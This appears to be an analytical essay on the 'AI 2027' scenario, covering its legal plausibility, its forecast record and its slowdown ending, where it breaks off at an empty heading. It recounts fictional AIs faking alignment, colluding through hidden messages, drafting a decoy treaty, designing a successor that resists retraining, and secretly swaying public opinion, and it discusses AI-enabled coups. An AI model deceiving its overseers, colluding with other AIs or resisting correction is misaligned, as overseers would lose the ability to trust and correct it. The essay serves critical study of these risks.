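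Taking the data centres outright would be much harder to justify. The original Act let the government requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to lapse in 1953. In 1952, President Truman seized the country's steel mills without using that power, and the Supreme Court ruled against him in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* because Congress hadn't authorised the seizure. The Court now also expects clear permission from Congress before the executive makes decisions of vast economic and political significance, which would surely include moving almost a third of the world's AI computing to a new owner. In 2024, it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' own readings of ambiguous laws.

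Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, discusses a real dispute over the Act and concludes that whether the Act authorizes a demand depends on what the government asks for, with ambiguities that could favor either side. By that test, a demand for computing time is much safer legally than a demand that five companies give up their research and join a competitor.

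The story avoids the problem by having everyone cooperate. Kokotajlo and Lifland admit that if the chief executives resisted, the plan would be "a huge political and legal nightmare". In the story, the companies file no lawsuits and accept token payments for their computing power. Their cooperation makes a court ruling against the plan less likely, because courts can rule only on cases that somebody brings, and the people with the best case have joined the project. The Act also shields companies from damages claims when they comply with its orders, so an executive who likes the deal has good reason to ask for a formal order.

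Shareholders are the most likely to object. They would lose some of the world's most valuable assets for a token sum, while the executive who agreed to the deal gained shared command of a superintelligence. At least one of them would very likely sue, but the story doesn't mention shareholders.

In a footnote, Kokotajlo and Lifland explain that Congress and the courts are absent because they are too slow, too divided or deferential to the President, and too far out of the loop. The steel case suggests that courts can act quickly. Truman seized the mills on 8 April 1952 and lost in the Supreme Court on 2 June, eight weeks later. But events in *AI 2027* move so fast that within eight weeks OpenBrain would have built Safer-2 on the pooled chips, and the government would be arguing in court that returning them meant losing to China.

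Congress is angry throughout the story but achieves little. After the subpoenas, it passes some payments for displaced workers but never legislates on the committee. It could abolish the committee by law, but the President sits on the committee and could veto the bill, and overriding the veto would take two-thirds majorities in both houses. Congress could also let most of the Act's powers expire by not renewing them. Cecire (2025), in *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act in the Era of Defense Mobilization*, described these powers as nearing expiration in 2025 and thought renewal likely. NTU, a taxpayers' advocacy group, urges Congress in *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* to consider reforms before renewal, because presidents have stretched the Act to new uses. Refusing to renew would limit future orders, but it would come too late if the chips had already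 been transferred.

### How the government has treated AI companies

On 24 February 2026 the real Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act unless the company accepted the Pentagon's terms by that Friday. According to Rozenshtein, Anthropic was refusing to let the military use its AI for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance.

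AP reported that some experts thought this use of the Act was unprecedented and could bring legal challenges. Bloomberg Government's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026) likewise described a risk of a huge legal fight. The first confrontation did not lead to a legal fight over the Act. Anthropic refused, and the government instead carried out another of its threats by designating the company a supply-chain risk. In a law-firm commentary on the designation, Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026) call the original threat probably the most expansive attempt at AI regulation in American history.

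In *AI 2027*, officials first plan to use the Act against AI companies in August 2027. Real officials turned to it a year and a half earlier, which is a point in the scenario's favour. But Hegseth wanted to use one company's model on his own terms and had no plan to pool every company's chips, and the chief executive still refused. The merger in the scenario requires five companies to agree to far more than Hegseth asked for.

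Anthropic could refuse in this dispute because it was a separate company with its own rules for its own model. A merger would remove that independence. In the story, the AI's rules are in the Spec, and the President has a seat on the committee that writes it.

The government went further in June 2026, when its order led Anthropic to disable its two newest models. In both confrontations, the government used its power as a customer and a regulator against a leading company, but it did not put an official into Anthropic's management. The White House in *AI 2027* prefers to work from inside the company it favours.

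There is now a real committee with a similar name. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) reports that the defence authorisation act for the 2026 fiscal year requires an AI Futures Steering Committee, in which senior Pentagon officials will write policy on evaluating, governing and reducing the risks of advanced AI, including artificial general intelligence. Unlike the fictional committee, it was created by Congress, isn't run by company executives, and makes policy for one department instead of commanding a company's AI. It is weak evidence that officials would want something like the Oversight Committee, and better evidence that Congress could be more involved than Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose. A Senate subcommittee also heard testimony from Kokotajlo on 30 September 2026, according to AI Futures Project.

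### The forecast's record so far

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's review of its own forecasts, found that progress on quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace and that most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, was 74.5% in mid-2025, below the scenario's forecast of 85%. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion forecast for the leading company.

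The 65% is an average over categories, and averaging over the individual predictions instead gives 75%. Progress in the length of coding task that AI can handle was at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the team's model, but 66% of the pace on the team's published graph, because the graph contained an error. One reader who assessed the scenario in late 2025 put its accuracy at 75–80%. The blogger titotal was more critical and found faults in the model behind the scenario's dates. Lifland told AXRP that the team had corrected some of them, though he thought the critique was too dismissive of this kind of work.

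None of these grades covers the politics, which mostly starts in 2027, but one of the misses matters for it. The scenario puts OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its American competitors, and the team now thinks the real lead was zero to two months. A reader complained that the grading didn't identify which company was ahead, and doubted that any single one was. Lifland told AXRP that OpenAI seemed to be in front when the team began writing, and that by the time they had second thoughts, changing the lead would have affected the whole story. He also thinks they could have foreseen a close race, because OpenAI's early advantage came mostly from a head start in using computing power.

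The merger would be less plausible in a close race. The trailing companies in *AI 2027* know they are losing. In July 2027 they lobby for rules to slow OpenBrain down, and by November a place in its project is the best offer they can expect. If four companies each thought they might win, none would have much reason to sell its chips for a token payment and work under a competitor. The government would also have no obvious company to build the project around. Lifland said that several leading companies could check each other and make concentrated power somewhat less likely, but that a government with a favourite could probably still help it crush the others, even if all were about equally good.

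A close race would also make the leak less shocking. The public outcry in October 2027 comes in large part from OpenBrain having kept its best models to itself for months, and Lifland expects a smaller gap between internal and public models when companies are closely matched.

The slower pace also has a political consequence, because it delays the committee. The scenario appeared in April 2025 and creates the committee 30 months later. At 65% of the scenario's pace, that takes 30 / 0.65 ≈ 46 months, which moves the committee to February 2029. The team's later forecasts give a similar date. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median forecast for the full automation of coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, about 15 months after the equivalent point in the story. If everything else shifts by the same amount, the committee appears in January 2029. *Q2.5 2026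 Timelines Update* (2026), from August, shortened the team's timelines slightly again.

On either calculation, the committee would form within weeks of a presidential inauguration instead of a year before an election. In the story, members agree to equal access partly because they fear what Congress, the courts and the public would do if the committee seemed to be choosing the next president. A committee formed in early 2029 would have almost four years before the next presidential election, and by then its AI would be far better than Safer-3.

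## "AI 2027" (2025): what the AI does once it steers policy

In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the Oversight Committee commands OpenBrain's AI, but by February 2028 it depends on the AI to know what is going on. Over the next two years, the AI moves from answering the President's questions to negotiating a treaty, doing the work of civil servants and planning the overthrow of China's government.

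### Three options for the President

The AI at this stage is Safer-3, which beats top human experts at nearly every cognitive task. OpenBrain's chief executive consults it on most of his decisions, and the President consults it on geopolitics. According to a footnote in *AI 2027*, its copies keep finished reports ready on the 100 questions they expect most. They can write a report on any other question 100 times faster than the best human analysts, so the President would have the AI's answer before a human adviser who disagreed could prepare a response.

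Safer-3 is frank about the drawbacks of each option for dealing with China. If America holds back, China may gain an overwhelming lead by putting self-improving AIs into its army and economy. If America races, China may notice that it is losing and go to war, possibly with nuclear weapons. A deal would give each side most of what it wants. It would also buy time, which Safer-3 thinks would reduce the danger of people losing control of its successors. The President chooses to race anyway, under the slogan "We win, they lose", which the investor Marc Andreessen had proposed. He hopes that China won't fight, and that if it does, the two sides can make a deal before the war turns nuclear.

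The president makes this decision himself, and he picks the most aggressive option on a list that Safer-3 wrote. Two months earlier, diplomats were debating whether to do nothing, go to war, pause AI development, merge the two countries' research or set up an international regulator. Safer-3's list combines the last three into a single option, "make a deal". A president who reads only the summary could miss how different those deals would be.

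His advisers and the committee know what he has chosen. The public sees the results, such as special economic zones where AIs can build robot factories without the usual permits. China announces similar zones, because its own AI is making similar arguments to its leaders.

### The summit in June

Safer-4 replaces Safer-3 in April. Hundreds of thousands of copies do research at 40 times human speed, and OpenBrain's staff can't keep up. The evidence that Safer-4 is aligned looks sound, but AIs wrote most of it, and the staff know that if it is wrong they will find out too late. The President has to take Safer-4's alignment on trust, though a reader can be confident of it because the plot requires it.

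By the June summit, AIs are steering the talks on both sides. Safer-4 advises the Americans through earpieces, and a model called DeepCent-2 advises the Chinese on laptops. China's leaders had doubts about their AI at first. They had heard about the trouble at OpenBrain, and DeepCent suspected that one of its own earlier models was misaligned too, but the company couldn't slow down to fix the problem without falling further behind. Since then, DeepCent-2 has become superhumanly persuasive, been deployed in the armed forces and begun advising the government. It has had time to supply plenty of evidence that it is trustworthy.

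Safer-4 strongly suspects that DeepCent-2 is only pretending to be aligned. American diplomats pass on the warning and offer to prove it if they can examine the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI. The Chinese suspect a trick and refuse, which is sensible because anyone who has the weights can copy the model. The Americans then offer a set of tests that China can run in its own data centres. The Chinese get older models to build and run the tests, and DeepCent-2 passes. The conversation breaks down when the Americans ask how long DeepCent-2 has been in charge of security at those data centres.

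The American diplomats have told the truth as far as they know it, and it has got them nowhere.

### The deal in July

DeepCent-2 now makes Safer-4 an offer without telling the Chinese government, possibly through euphemisms in its public writing that Safer-4 can decode and people can't. DeepCent-2 admits that it is completely misaligned. It wants to keep accumulating power, computers and certain kinds of information forever, sees the Chinese population as an annoying obstacle, and would betray them for little in return.

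Safer-4 replies that its own alignment training worked. It says its American masters aren't yet ambitious enough, but that one day it will help them fill the universe with utopian colonies of Americans and their allies. This is a strange offer from an obedient AI, because nobody has asked it for colonies and it is already bargaining based on what it expects its masters to want later.

The two AIs divide the resources in space, with most going to Safer-4 and the rest to DeepCent-2. DeepCent-2 cares little about Earth and will let Safer-4 do almost anything there. If Safer-4 wants to replace the Chinese government with an American puppet state, DeepCent-2 will help in return for a few more percent of the resources.

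They also draft a second treaty, a decoy for people to read, which gives America and China practically everything they want. The two AIs will jointly design a new AI, Consensus-1, to enforce it. Consensus-1 will put the treaty above any later order and resist any attempt to retrain it. Both countries will replace their chips with new ones that can run only Consensus-1. Beijing doesn't know that Consensus-1 will also enforce the secret treaty.

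DeepCent-2 tells China's leaders only about the decoy. Safer-4 reports the whole discussion accurately to the White House, so the American government knows that a hostile AI is advising Beijing, will own part of the solar system and beyond, and is willing to help bring down the Chinese government. Both governments approve the treaty, and people in both countries are delighted with the version they have seen. Members of the Oversight Committee could presumably read about the discussion in the logs. Voters learn none of it before the November election, which the Vice President wins easily after trailing badly in March. The treaty is one of the main reasons for his recovery.

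The White House knows only what Safer-4 reports, because no human can read the original messages. If Safer-4 were also misaligned, it could give the President a decoy too, and he would be deceived as badly as the Chinese leaders were. Something very similar happens in the race ending, where two misaligned AIs design a Consensus-1 that serves only them. A president would struggle to tell the two deals apart from the paperwork.

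### Why the AIs don't need to trust each other

*AI 2027* compares the division of space to a calculation in game theory. If Safer-4's side had an 80% chance of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of what they were fighting over, fighting would be worth an average of 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the total to Safer-4 and 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% to DeepCent-2. Any peaceful split that gives Safer-4 between 64% and 84% is better for both. If they share equally the 20% saved by avoiding war, the split is 74% to 26%.

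Human governments can make this calculation too, but they still go to war, sometimes because each side misjudges the other's strength and sometimes because neither trusts the other to keep its word. Consensus-1 addresses the lack of trust. If both AIs can inspect the machine that will enforce their promises, neither has to trust the other to keep them.

To get through the months before that machine is in charge, the countries replace their chips in small steps. If each side swaps 2% of its chips and then waits for the other, a side that backs out gains one step at most. They can also start with the most important chips, so that a side would lose a lot by backing out even early on. Once a large majority of chips on both sides run Consensus-1, the few that someone has hidden shouldn't matter.

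The weak point is the inspection, in which each AI has to be sure that the other hasn't built a loophole into Consensus-1. DeepCent-2 has more to fear because it is the weaker party. "AI 2027" has them agree on the mechanism quickly and doesn't explain how they would check it.

### A treaty that outlasts elections

In *AI 2027*, a US president in the 2030s could announce a withdrawal from the treaty with China, but the computers running the country's factories and armed forces would go on enforcing it. To attack China, the president would first have to win what the scenario calls a tough civil war. By contrast, a new government today can usually leave an old treaty. In 2002 George W. Bush took the United States out of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, thirty years after Richard Nixon signed it.

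The replacement of chips begins in August 2028 and takes several months. In October the new chips are still a minority, though a significant one. Whoever wins the election takes office in January, when there may be little or no time left to stop the process. Nobody in the story mentions the Senate, which must approve treaties by a two-thirds majority, although presidents often avoid this vote by calling a deal an executive agreement. A Senate debate would have been about the decoy anyway, unless the White House had disclosed the rest.

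China has less reason to strike first if it knows that the next American president can't break the treaty, and the arms build-up does slow down over the summer. But nobody can correct a mistake in the treaty either. A footnote lists the allocation of property in space among the questions that society or the government will have to settle after 2028. By then the two AIs have already given part of that property to DeepCent-2, and no legislature can take it back.

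The committee has bound itself too, because Consensus-1 ranks the treaty above all future orders, including the committee's own. A footnote to the race ending uses the term "conditioners" from C. S. Lewis's *The Abolition of Man*, where it means people with the power to shape all later generations as they please. According to the footnote, the conditioners are the misaligned AIs in the race ending and the Oversight Committee in the slowdown ending.

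### Would China accept the chips?

In December 2027 the two governments had already considered ways to check each other's computers. They could have used spies, switched off their chips under inspection, or trusted AI lie detectors. The most promising idea was to fit every advanced chip with tamper-resistant hardware that reports what the chip is doing. Each country would help design the other's devices, watch their installation and send inspectors afterwards. The AIs were confident that this could work, but the governments did nothing because neither was convinced or wanted to be seen giving in.

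Seven months later both sides accept something more drastic. They are more frightened by then, and the public wants a deal, but the main change on the Chinese side is that DeepCent-2 recommends it. Beijing would plausibly accept the chips if it trusted DeepCent-2 as much as AI 2027 supposes, but that trust is harder to believe. The Chinese Communist Party guards its control of the army closely, it knew that OpenBrain's AI had deceived its makers, and the Americans had warned it only a month before. AI 2027 explains the trust by saying that the Party couldn't risk falling behind. That may be enough, since governments do take risks in an arms race that they would never take otherwise.

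A warier Chinese government would be a problem for the plot. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, a later critique of the AI Futures Project's plan for an open agreement, Friedman points out that checking compliance is no use if one side finds the terms unacceptable. A deal generous enough for China would probably fail in Washington, while one that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like "technologically enforced containment". The July deal gets around this problem by partly replacing diplomacy with deception. Beijing agrees to a treaty that looks fair, and Washington agrees knowing that the real one favours America.

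An honest treaty would have visible drawbacks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which includes a draft text to postpone superintelligence, possibly by decades, acknowledges that America might lose its lead and that inspections might leak secrets. The decoy treaty in *AI 2027* gives both countries nearly everything they want, but the scenario doesn't list its terms, so readers can't check whether any real treaty could do the same.

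Hidden chips might also matter more than the two AIs assume. In *AI 2027*, a secret data centre with 5% of a country's former computing power can do research only about 5% as fast, so cheating brings no quick advantage. But a commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of its later plan asked what would happen if researchers found a far more efficient way to run superintelligence. Both governments could then run many superintelligent AIs in secret, and each would know this about the other. The same discovery would undermine Consensus-1, which depends on whoever controls most of the chips having most of the power.

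The researcher Max Harms doubts the people in the slowdown ending more than the AIs. In *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), he writes that the ending contains "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles" and that readers should take it as an exercise in hope. He finds it quite believable that two superintelligences could design a successor that divides resources fairly. But he expects both countries to keep doing secret research while they pretend to cooperate. If they did pause, he thinks people who wanted to go faster would take their models to other countries and start again there. He also can't see what would hold politics together in a world this tense without a rogue superintelligence steering everyone towards its own ends.

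### AI officials and public opinion

The AI's role at home grows with much less drama. By October 2028, copies of Safer-4 work inside the government and manage job losses so skilfully that people are happy to be replaced. Tax revenue rises with the economy, and politicians who take Safer-4's advice are unusually generous to those who have lost out. At the Food and Drug Administration, superintelligent officials help approve the new treatments that arrive every week. In Hammond's timeline, the same agency collapses under the volume of new drugs because it never gets AI of its own.

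Nobody in the story passes a law to bring in these officials, and the scenario doesn't identify who decided to bring them in. Citizens at least know about them and can judge the results, such as whether a cure has arrived or whether unemployed drivers receive their payments.

The AI also works on public opinion. In March 2028 most Americans want AI development to stop, and OpenBrain's net approval is about minus 20%. In May the company releases a smaller, still superhuman version of Safer-4 to the public, with instructions to improve how people feel about AI. According to a footnote in *AI 2027*, "The public is not told about these instructions." By September the public mood has changed completely. The scenario gives publicly known reasons for this, including the treaty, a slower arms build-up and more openness from the government, but doesn't separate their effect from the chatbot's.

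Velez and colleagues' real experiment suggests that the chatbot's share might be small. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion hardly changed their users' views on a basic income, mainly because the subject rarely came up. But an AI with an interest in its own reputation has an easier job, because every good answer it gives on any subject is an argument for AI, and the AI in "AI 2027" is also more persuasive than any human.

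In 2029 most people have a superintelligent adviser on their phones. It does its best to answer honestly, "except on certain topics". The scenario doesn't specify the topics or who chose them. The government also runs a superintelligent surveillance system, which mostly targets real crime. The current version of the AI, Safer-∞, is good enough at public relations to smooth over much of the dissent. Some people want to ask Safer-∞ how humanity should live now that almost nobody's work is needed. Others object that it could talk humanity into anything, so asking it would amount to letting it decide.

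They have a point, and it applies to smaller questions too. Suppose a citizen objects to the surveillance. The AI adviser she uses to look into it isn't allowed to discuss it, and the neighbours she argues with have the same adviser. The government has a say in what she can find out, even though nobody has arrested or censored her and she can vote for whoever she likes. In a footnote, *AI 2027* counts it as subverting democracy if the committee uses a web of lies to hide its power and permanently denies people access to honest superintelligent AI. Whether the restrictions on the phones of 2029 go that far depends on which topics are off limits.

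### The overthrow of China's government

Around 2030, large pro-democracy protests break out in China, and the Party's own AI systems sabotage its attempt to suppress them. The leaders conclude, correctly, that DeepCent-2 has betrayed them. The protests turn into a bloodless coup, aided by drones, and democratic elections follow. The American and Chinese superintelligences had been planning this for years.

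The scenario doesn't mention an order from the President. He or his predecessor could have known that it was possible, since Safer-4 reported the July deal in full, but that doesn't mean either of them chose it. It is also unclear how much of the uprising was the protesters' own doing. They may have wanted democracy all along and found that the police could no longer stop them. But the scenario calls the protests surprisingly widespread, and an AI that had prepared for them for years could also have encouraged them.

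Similar events follow elsewhere, and other conflicts fade away or end in America's favour. Countries join a federal world government under the United Nations name but obviously under American control. The scenario doesn't describe a vote on joining. A Brazilian or a Nigerian might gain peace and a basic income, but the government's leaders answer at most to American voters.

This ending also requires remarkably little resistance. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects that the leading AI acquires godlike power in the scenario while everyone else stands still. He was writing mainly about the race ending, but the objection applies here too. By 2030 other countries have had two years of extraordinary inventions and could have used some of them for defence. They might still fail if all their advanced AI comes from America.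 The scenario does describe Europe's own efforts as insufficient, but it says little about what anyone tried.

### Whether the good outcome needs the deceit

Safer-4 deceives many people during these two years, but this doesn't make it misaligned. Its developers wanted an AI that carries out the goals in its Spec on behalf of those in command, and it tells the White House the truth. It misleads only outsiders: the Chinese leadership and the ordinary users who don't know it has instructions to make them like AI.

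Some of the deceit is hard to avoid in June 2028. The Americans try telling the truth first, but Beijing doesn't believe them. DeepCent-2 has by then become so important to China's army and government that peace probably requires its cooperation, and it wants something in return. A president who refused on principle might end up at war. "AI 2027" considers in a footnote whether American leaders could have sworn to the truth under an AI lie detector, but China wouldn't have trusted an American detector, and DeepCent-2 could have sabotaged a Chinese one.

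The overthrow of the Chinese government is harder to excuse as a way to prevent war. DeepCent-2 offers it as an extra in exchange for a few more percent of the resources, and the treaty would have kept the peace without it. The secret instruction to the public chatbot doesn't prevent a war either, and the winning side wanted both things and could now have them.

The blogger SE Gyges thinks the plot makes such choices look better than they are. In *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, an exchange with a commenter on the forum LessWrong, Gyges objects that Chinese AI always turns out misaligned in the scenario and only American AI has a chance of being aligned, so making AI safe and beating China become the same goal. *AI 2027* does give a reason: DeepCent is behind and can't risk slowing down. Still, the July deal and China's turn to democracy in this ending both depend on DeepCent-2 betraying Beijing.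 A loyal DeepCent-2 would have bargained for the Party's survival, and the two AIs might have agreed on a treaty that kept the Party in power forever.

Gyges also thinks the scenario gives too little emphasis to its most important event, in which an American company and its allies in government end up controlling the world, its elections and a surveillance system. The commenter answered that *AI 2027* has two separate sections on power grabs and on who rules the future. Gyges replied that this was still far too little. Vice President JD Vance said that he had read *AI 2027*. When the interviewer Ross Douthat asked him whether America could pause if AI got out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause. Gyges took this as proof that the warning had failed. Another commenter found it encouraging that a vice president would consider a pause at all.

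Kokotajlo and his colleagues don't defend the methods in this ending, and they call its technical assumptions optimistic. Their own proposal, *AI 2040*, also has America and China make a deal about chips, but in public. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, each country audits the other's chips, and they keep track of about 98.5% of them. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* singles out the plan's requirement that AI developers share their research openly. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, people could also reverse the arrangement, and would hand control to AIs only once they knew the AIs were aligned. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, the White House accepts Consensus-1 in July 2028 on the word of an AI whose safety tests other AIs wrote, and gives up the power to change its mind.

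## Would the committee in "AI 2027" give up its control?

In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the United States dominates a new world government by 2030, and the Oversight Committee has commanded the leading AI for more than two years. In an appendix, Kokotajlo and his co-authors say the committee's members could plausibly give that power back or keep it, and they describe both outcomes.

Either way, "AI 2027" suggests that the arrangement of 2028 can't last. The committee has the hard power but mostly leaves elections alone. Sooner or later people will discover how much power it has, because intelligence has become so cheap that anyone could have an AI investigate who runs the country. They will then demand that democratic institutions take over. The committee can give up control, or it can use its AI to undermine democracy, possibly after removing some of its own members. If it undermines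 democracy, it can probably stay in power indefinitely.

### How the committee might let go

In the hopeful version, some committee members would prefer that many people share power, and they are well placed to push for it. If their colleagues start plotting, these members can go to the press or to Congress. Congress would probably demand that a more democratic body, such as Congress itself, control the AIs.

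Congress could do little against a united committee, because the AIs work throughout the government, industry and the armed forces. But if the committee is split, the AIs won't serve only one side, and Congress has some influence. An open conflict also makes compromise more attractive, since few members would want to defend the less democratic side in public.

If control passes to Congress, several hundred people have a say instead of ten or twenty, so it is more likely that a good number care about outsiders. Some members may want to keep the power for themselves, but others could delay them until the next election and let voters decide. Control might return to the public in stages this way.

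The weakest step is the claim that a split committee leaves the AIs neutral. If a bare majority can issue formal orders, an 8–7 split would put every AI on the side of the eight. The minority could still tell Congress what was happening, but Congress would still face a united force of AIs.

### How it might hold on

Some powerful people have no moral objection to seizing power, and they know it. According to *AI 2027*, the ambitious ones would challenge democracy if they expected to win. They could purge or overrule colleagues who objected, or placate them with a slightly larger share of the power.

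Other members might keep control out of fear. People often do illegal or unethical things to gain power, and a superintelligent investigator who asked the right questions could find the evidence. A member with something to hide could go to prison if they shared power. An amnesty might persuade some of these members to give up control, but nobody in the story offers one.

The AI also makes seizing power safer than it has ever been. The leader of a failed coup usually ends up in prison, in exile or dead. Safer-∞ could find a plan that was extremely unlikely to fail and perhaps required no violence. It could shape public opinion so that voters always wanted what the committee wanted. Elections would continue, and a member who would never order soldiers to fire on a crowd might easily accept this arrangement.

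A single member can't secretly ask the AI for such a plan, because every member can read the logs. A majority could ask for it openly, but its opponents would find out immediately and could alert journalists. The outcome might then depend on whether the AI could carry out the plan before journalists could verify the story.

### A struggle nobody outside would see

Kokotajlo and his colleagues think the main power struggle would most likely have happened in 2028, because Safer-4 could already foresee everything they describe. By 2030 the committee members probably all know whether their hold on power is secure, even if outsiders can't tell.

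In *AI 2027*, the committee votes in September 2028 to keep the AI's help to the President and his opponent roughly equal, even though the President's side is well represented on the committee and his opponent's is not. If the President gets advice on handling a crisis, his opponent gets the same advice and can try to stop him taking all the credit. The vote seems like a victory for the members who favour democracy, but a faction that meant to keep its power might have voted the same way, since a rigged election would draw attention to the committee and the Vice President was already five points ahead.

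The early date makes the hopeful version less plausible. In that version, members of Congress stall until the next election, but after November 2028 the next congressional election is in November 2030, about two years after the struggle is supposed to be over.

### How likely is a whistleblower?

Much of the hopeful version depends on somebody speaking out. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that ten members oppose a plot and each has a 20% chance of going public before it succeeds. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them does is

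1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89, or about 89%.

If the plotters first get rid of seven of the ten, the chance falls to 1 − 0.8³ ≈ 0.49, or about 49%.

Real colleagues don't decide independently, because they follow the same news and influence each other. They may also know they are being watched, which would make each of them less likely to talk. The table shows how much difference these assumptions make.

| How the dissenters behave | Ten dissenters | Three dissenters |
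|---|---|---|
| Each has a 20% chance, independently | 89% | 49% |
| Half the time the mood is calm and each has a 35% chance; half the time it is fearful and each has a 5% chance | 69% | 43% |
| Surveillance cuts each one's chance to 5% | 40% | 14% |
| All of them speak or none does, with a 20% chance that they speak | 20% | 20% |

In the last row, the ten dissenters all wait for someone else to go first, so they protect the public no more than one dissenter would. Surveillance weakens that protection nearly as much, and this committee has millions of fast AI workers that could watch its members.

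These figures also leave out the risk that a purged member would reveal the secret. A chief executive who has lost his seat has a grievance and less to lose by talking, so the plotters would have to keep him quiet as well as remove him.

Speaking out works only if people believe the whistleblower. The person who leaked the safety memo in October 2027 had a document that journalists could read. A committee member in late 2028 might have only an account of conversations with a superintelligence, which the other members could deny.

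### Three ways AI makes a coup easier

*AI-enabled coups*, an April 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines the general danger, and Kokotajlo and his colleagues refer their readers to it. *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), AXRP's interview with Davidson, a senior research fellow at Forethought, begins with how people stage coups without AI. As in Carl Shulman's account, plotters need helpers who might refuse. The report identifies three ways AI could remove this obstacle.

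A head of state or company chief could use AIs that obey only him to replace people who might refuse his orders. Leaders can already fill an institution with loyalists, but *AI 2027* points out that AIs could be more consistently and intensely loyal than the most devoted human.

Someone inside an AI company could also give a model a hidden loyalty, training it to serve everyone normally while secretly working for him. If that model then helped to build later ones, it could pass the loyalty on to them, and governments and armies might install them without suspecting anything.

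The last is exclusive access, in which a small group might have the best AI for strategy, hacking, persuasion or weapons design while everyone else has much weaker AI.

The Oversight Committee has exclusive access by design from November 2027, although OpenBrain reduces this advantage the following May by releasing a smaller superhuman model to the public. The committee's AIs are loyal to a group instead of one person, which is safer only as long as the members disagree. Secret loyalties are hard to hide at first because Safer-1 and Safer-2 reason in plain English that researchers can read. Safer-3 has a more advanced design, and people can't easily follow its reasoning, so they depend on Safer-2 to check it. From February 2028, a member looking for a secret loyalty would therefore have to trust another AI's findings, in the same year the power struggle is supposed to take place.

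Davidson and his co-authors recommend that companies let outsiders test their AIs for hidden loyalties, guard against staff secretly retraining them, and train them to refuse to help with coups. They also want several independent bodies to have access to the strongest capabilities, and governments to avoid relying on one supplier for military AI.

The appendix on power grabs in *AI 2027* contains similar proposals. Testers could try hard to trick military AIs into joining a coup before deployment. In a constitutional crisis with no clear answer, the AIs could follow their best reading of the law or leave the matter to the human armed forces. Companies could publish the principles by which an AI adviser chooses what to recommend. Kokotajlo and his colleagues expect many people to push for such measures, some out of idealism and some because they fear falling victim to someone else's coup.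 They also expect some powerful people to resist, and they don't predict who would win.

The committee carries out part of this agenda by keeping shared logs and banning unapproved changes to future AIs' goals. But it controls both, so no court or outside auditor can check them. Standing aside would also do less good each year, because the human armed forces would make up less and less of the country's military strength.

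### Would existing checks be enough?

People who trust existing checks can point to South Korea. On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Within about three hours, 190 legislators gathered there and voted unanimously to end martial law. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April. In its ruling, the court credited the citizens who resisted, as well as soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly.

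The case shows that a modern democracy can defeat a power grab overnight. It also supports Davidson's worry, because drones that obeyed the president would have carried out his orders more fully than half-hearted troops did. They might have prevented the vote by keeping legislators out of the parliament building.

A reader of AI Futures Project's blog argues that the law would probably slow a government that tried to reorganise the AI industry by decree. Nobody has ever used the Defense Production Act to set the pace of a technology, the reader says, and a new federal rule usually spends 12 to 24 months in public consultation. Companies can then sue, and a single district judge can suspend the rule. On this view, the government could still be in court two years later.

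This adds to the doubts about imposing the merger on unwilling companies, but it is less reassuring about a committee that already commands the AI. A faction could privately ask Safer-4 for a plan without publishing any rule that a judge could freeze.

The plotters might also be afraid to rely on AI. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that people who use AI to seize power have to trust it with the job, and can't easily use other people to keep it under control at the same time. A misaligned AI could then seize power for itself. Some members of the committee have this fear in November 2027, and it is one reason nobody acts. The fear fades as evidence builds up that the new models are aligned, so success at alignment removes one of the few checks that work on people with no scruples.

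### What real AI companies tell their models

The constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 already includes a rule against helping any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, the armed forces or the economy. The rule is on a short list of things Claude must never do, whatever the instructions or arguments. Anthropic's reasoning is much like Davidson's. The constitution asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that a power grab has always needed, and to refuse even if Anthropic asks.

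Claude is supposed to judge whether power is legitimate by considering how people gained it, whether courts, elections or a free press can hold them to account, and whether they act openly. The Oversight Committee does poorly on all three. A contract amendment created it, it answers to no court or voter in practice, and the Vice President avoids giving details about it.

There are two reasons why this rule might not have stopped the committee. First, Anthropic wrote the constitution for its general-access models and notes that some specialised ones don't fully fit it, and the committee's most powerful AI is not general-access. Second, Anthropic tells Claude not to sabotage its developer or resist retraining, even when it refuses to help with serious misconduct. This is a sensible precaution against a misaligned AI, but it means that the people in charge of training could respond to a refusal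 by building a model that wouldn't refuse. The rule would delay them, and more of the staff would find out what they were doing.

OpenAI's wording is more general. In the December 2025 version of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, the company says humanity should control how AI is used and how its behaviour is shaped. It promises not to let people use its models for mass surveillance, or to undermine human autonomy or erode participation in civic life. A hidden campaign to keep voters happy with the committee would seem to break that promise, but a well-run committee that left elections alone might not. The word "humanity" also leaves open which humans should give the orders.

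### The plan its authors recommend

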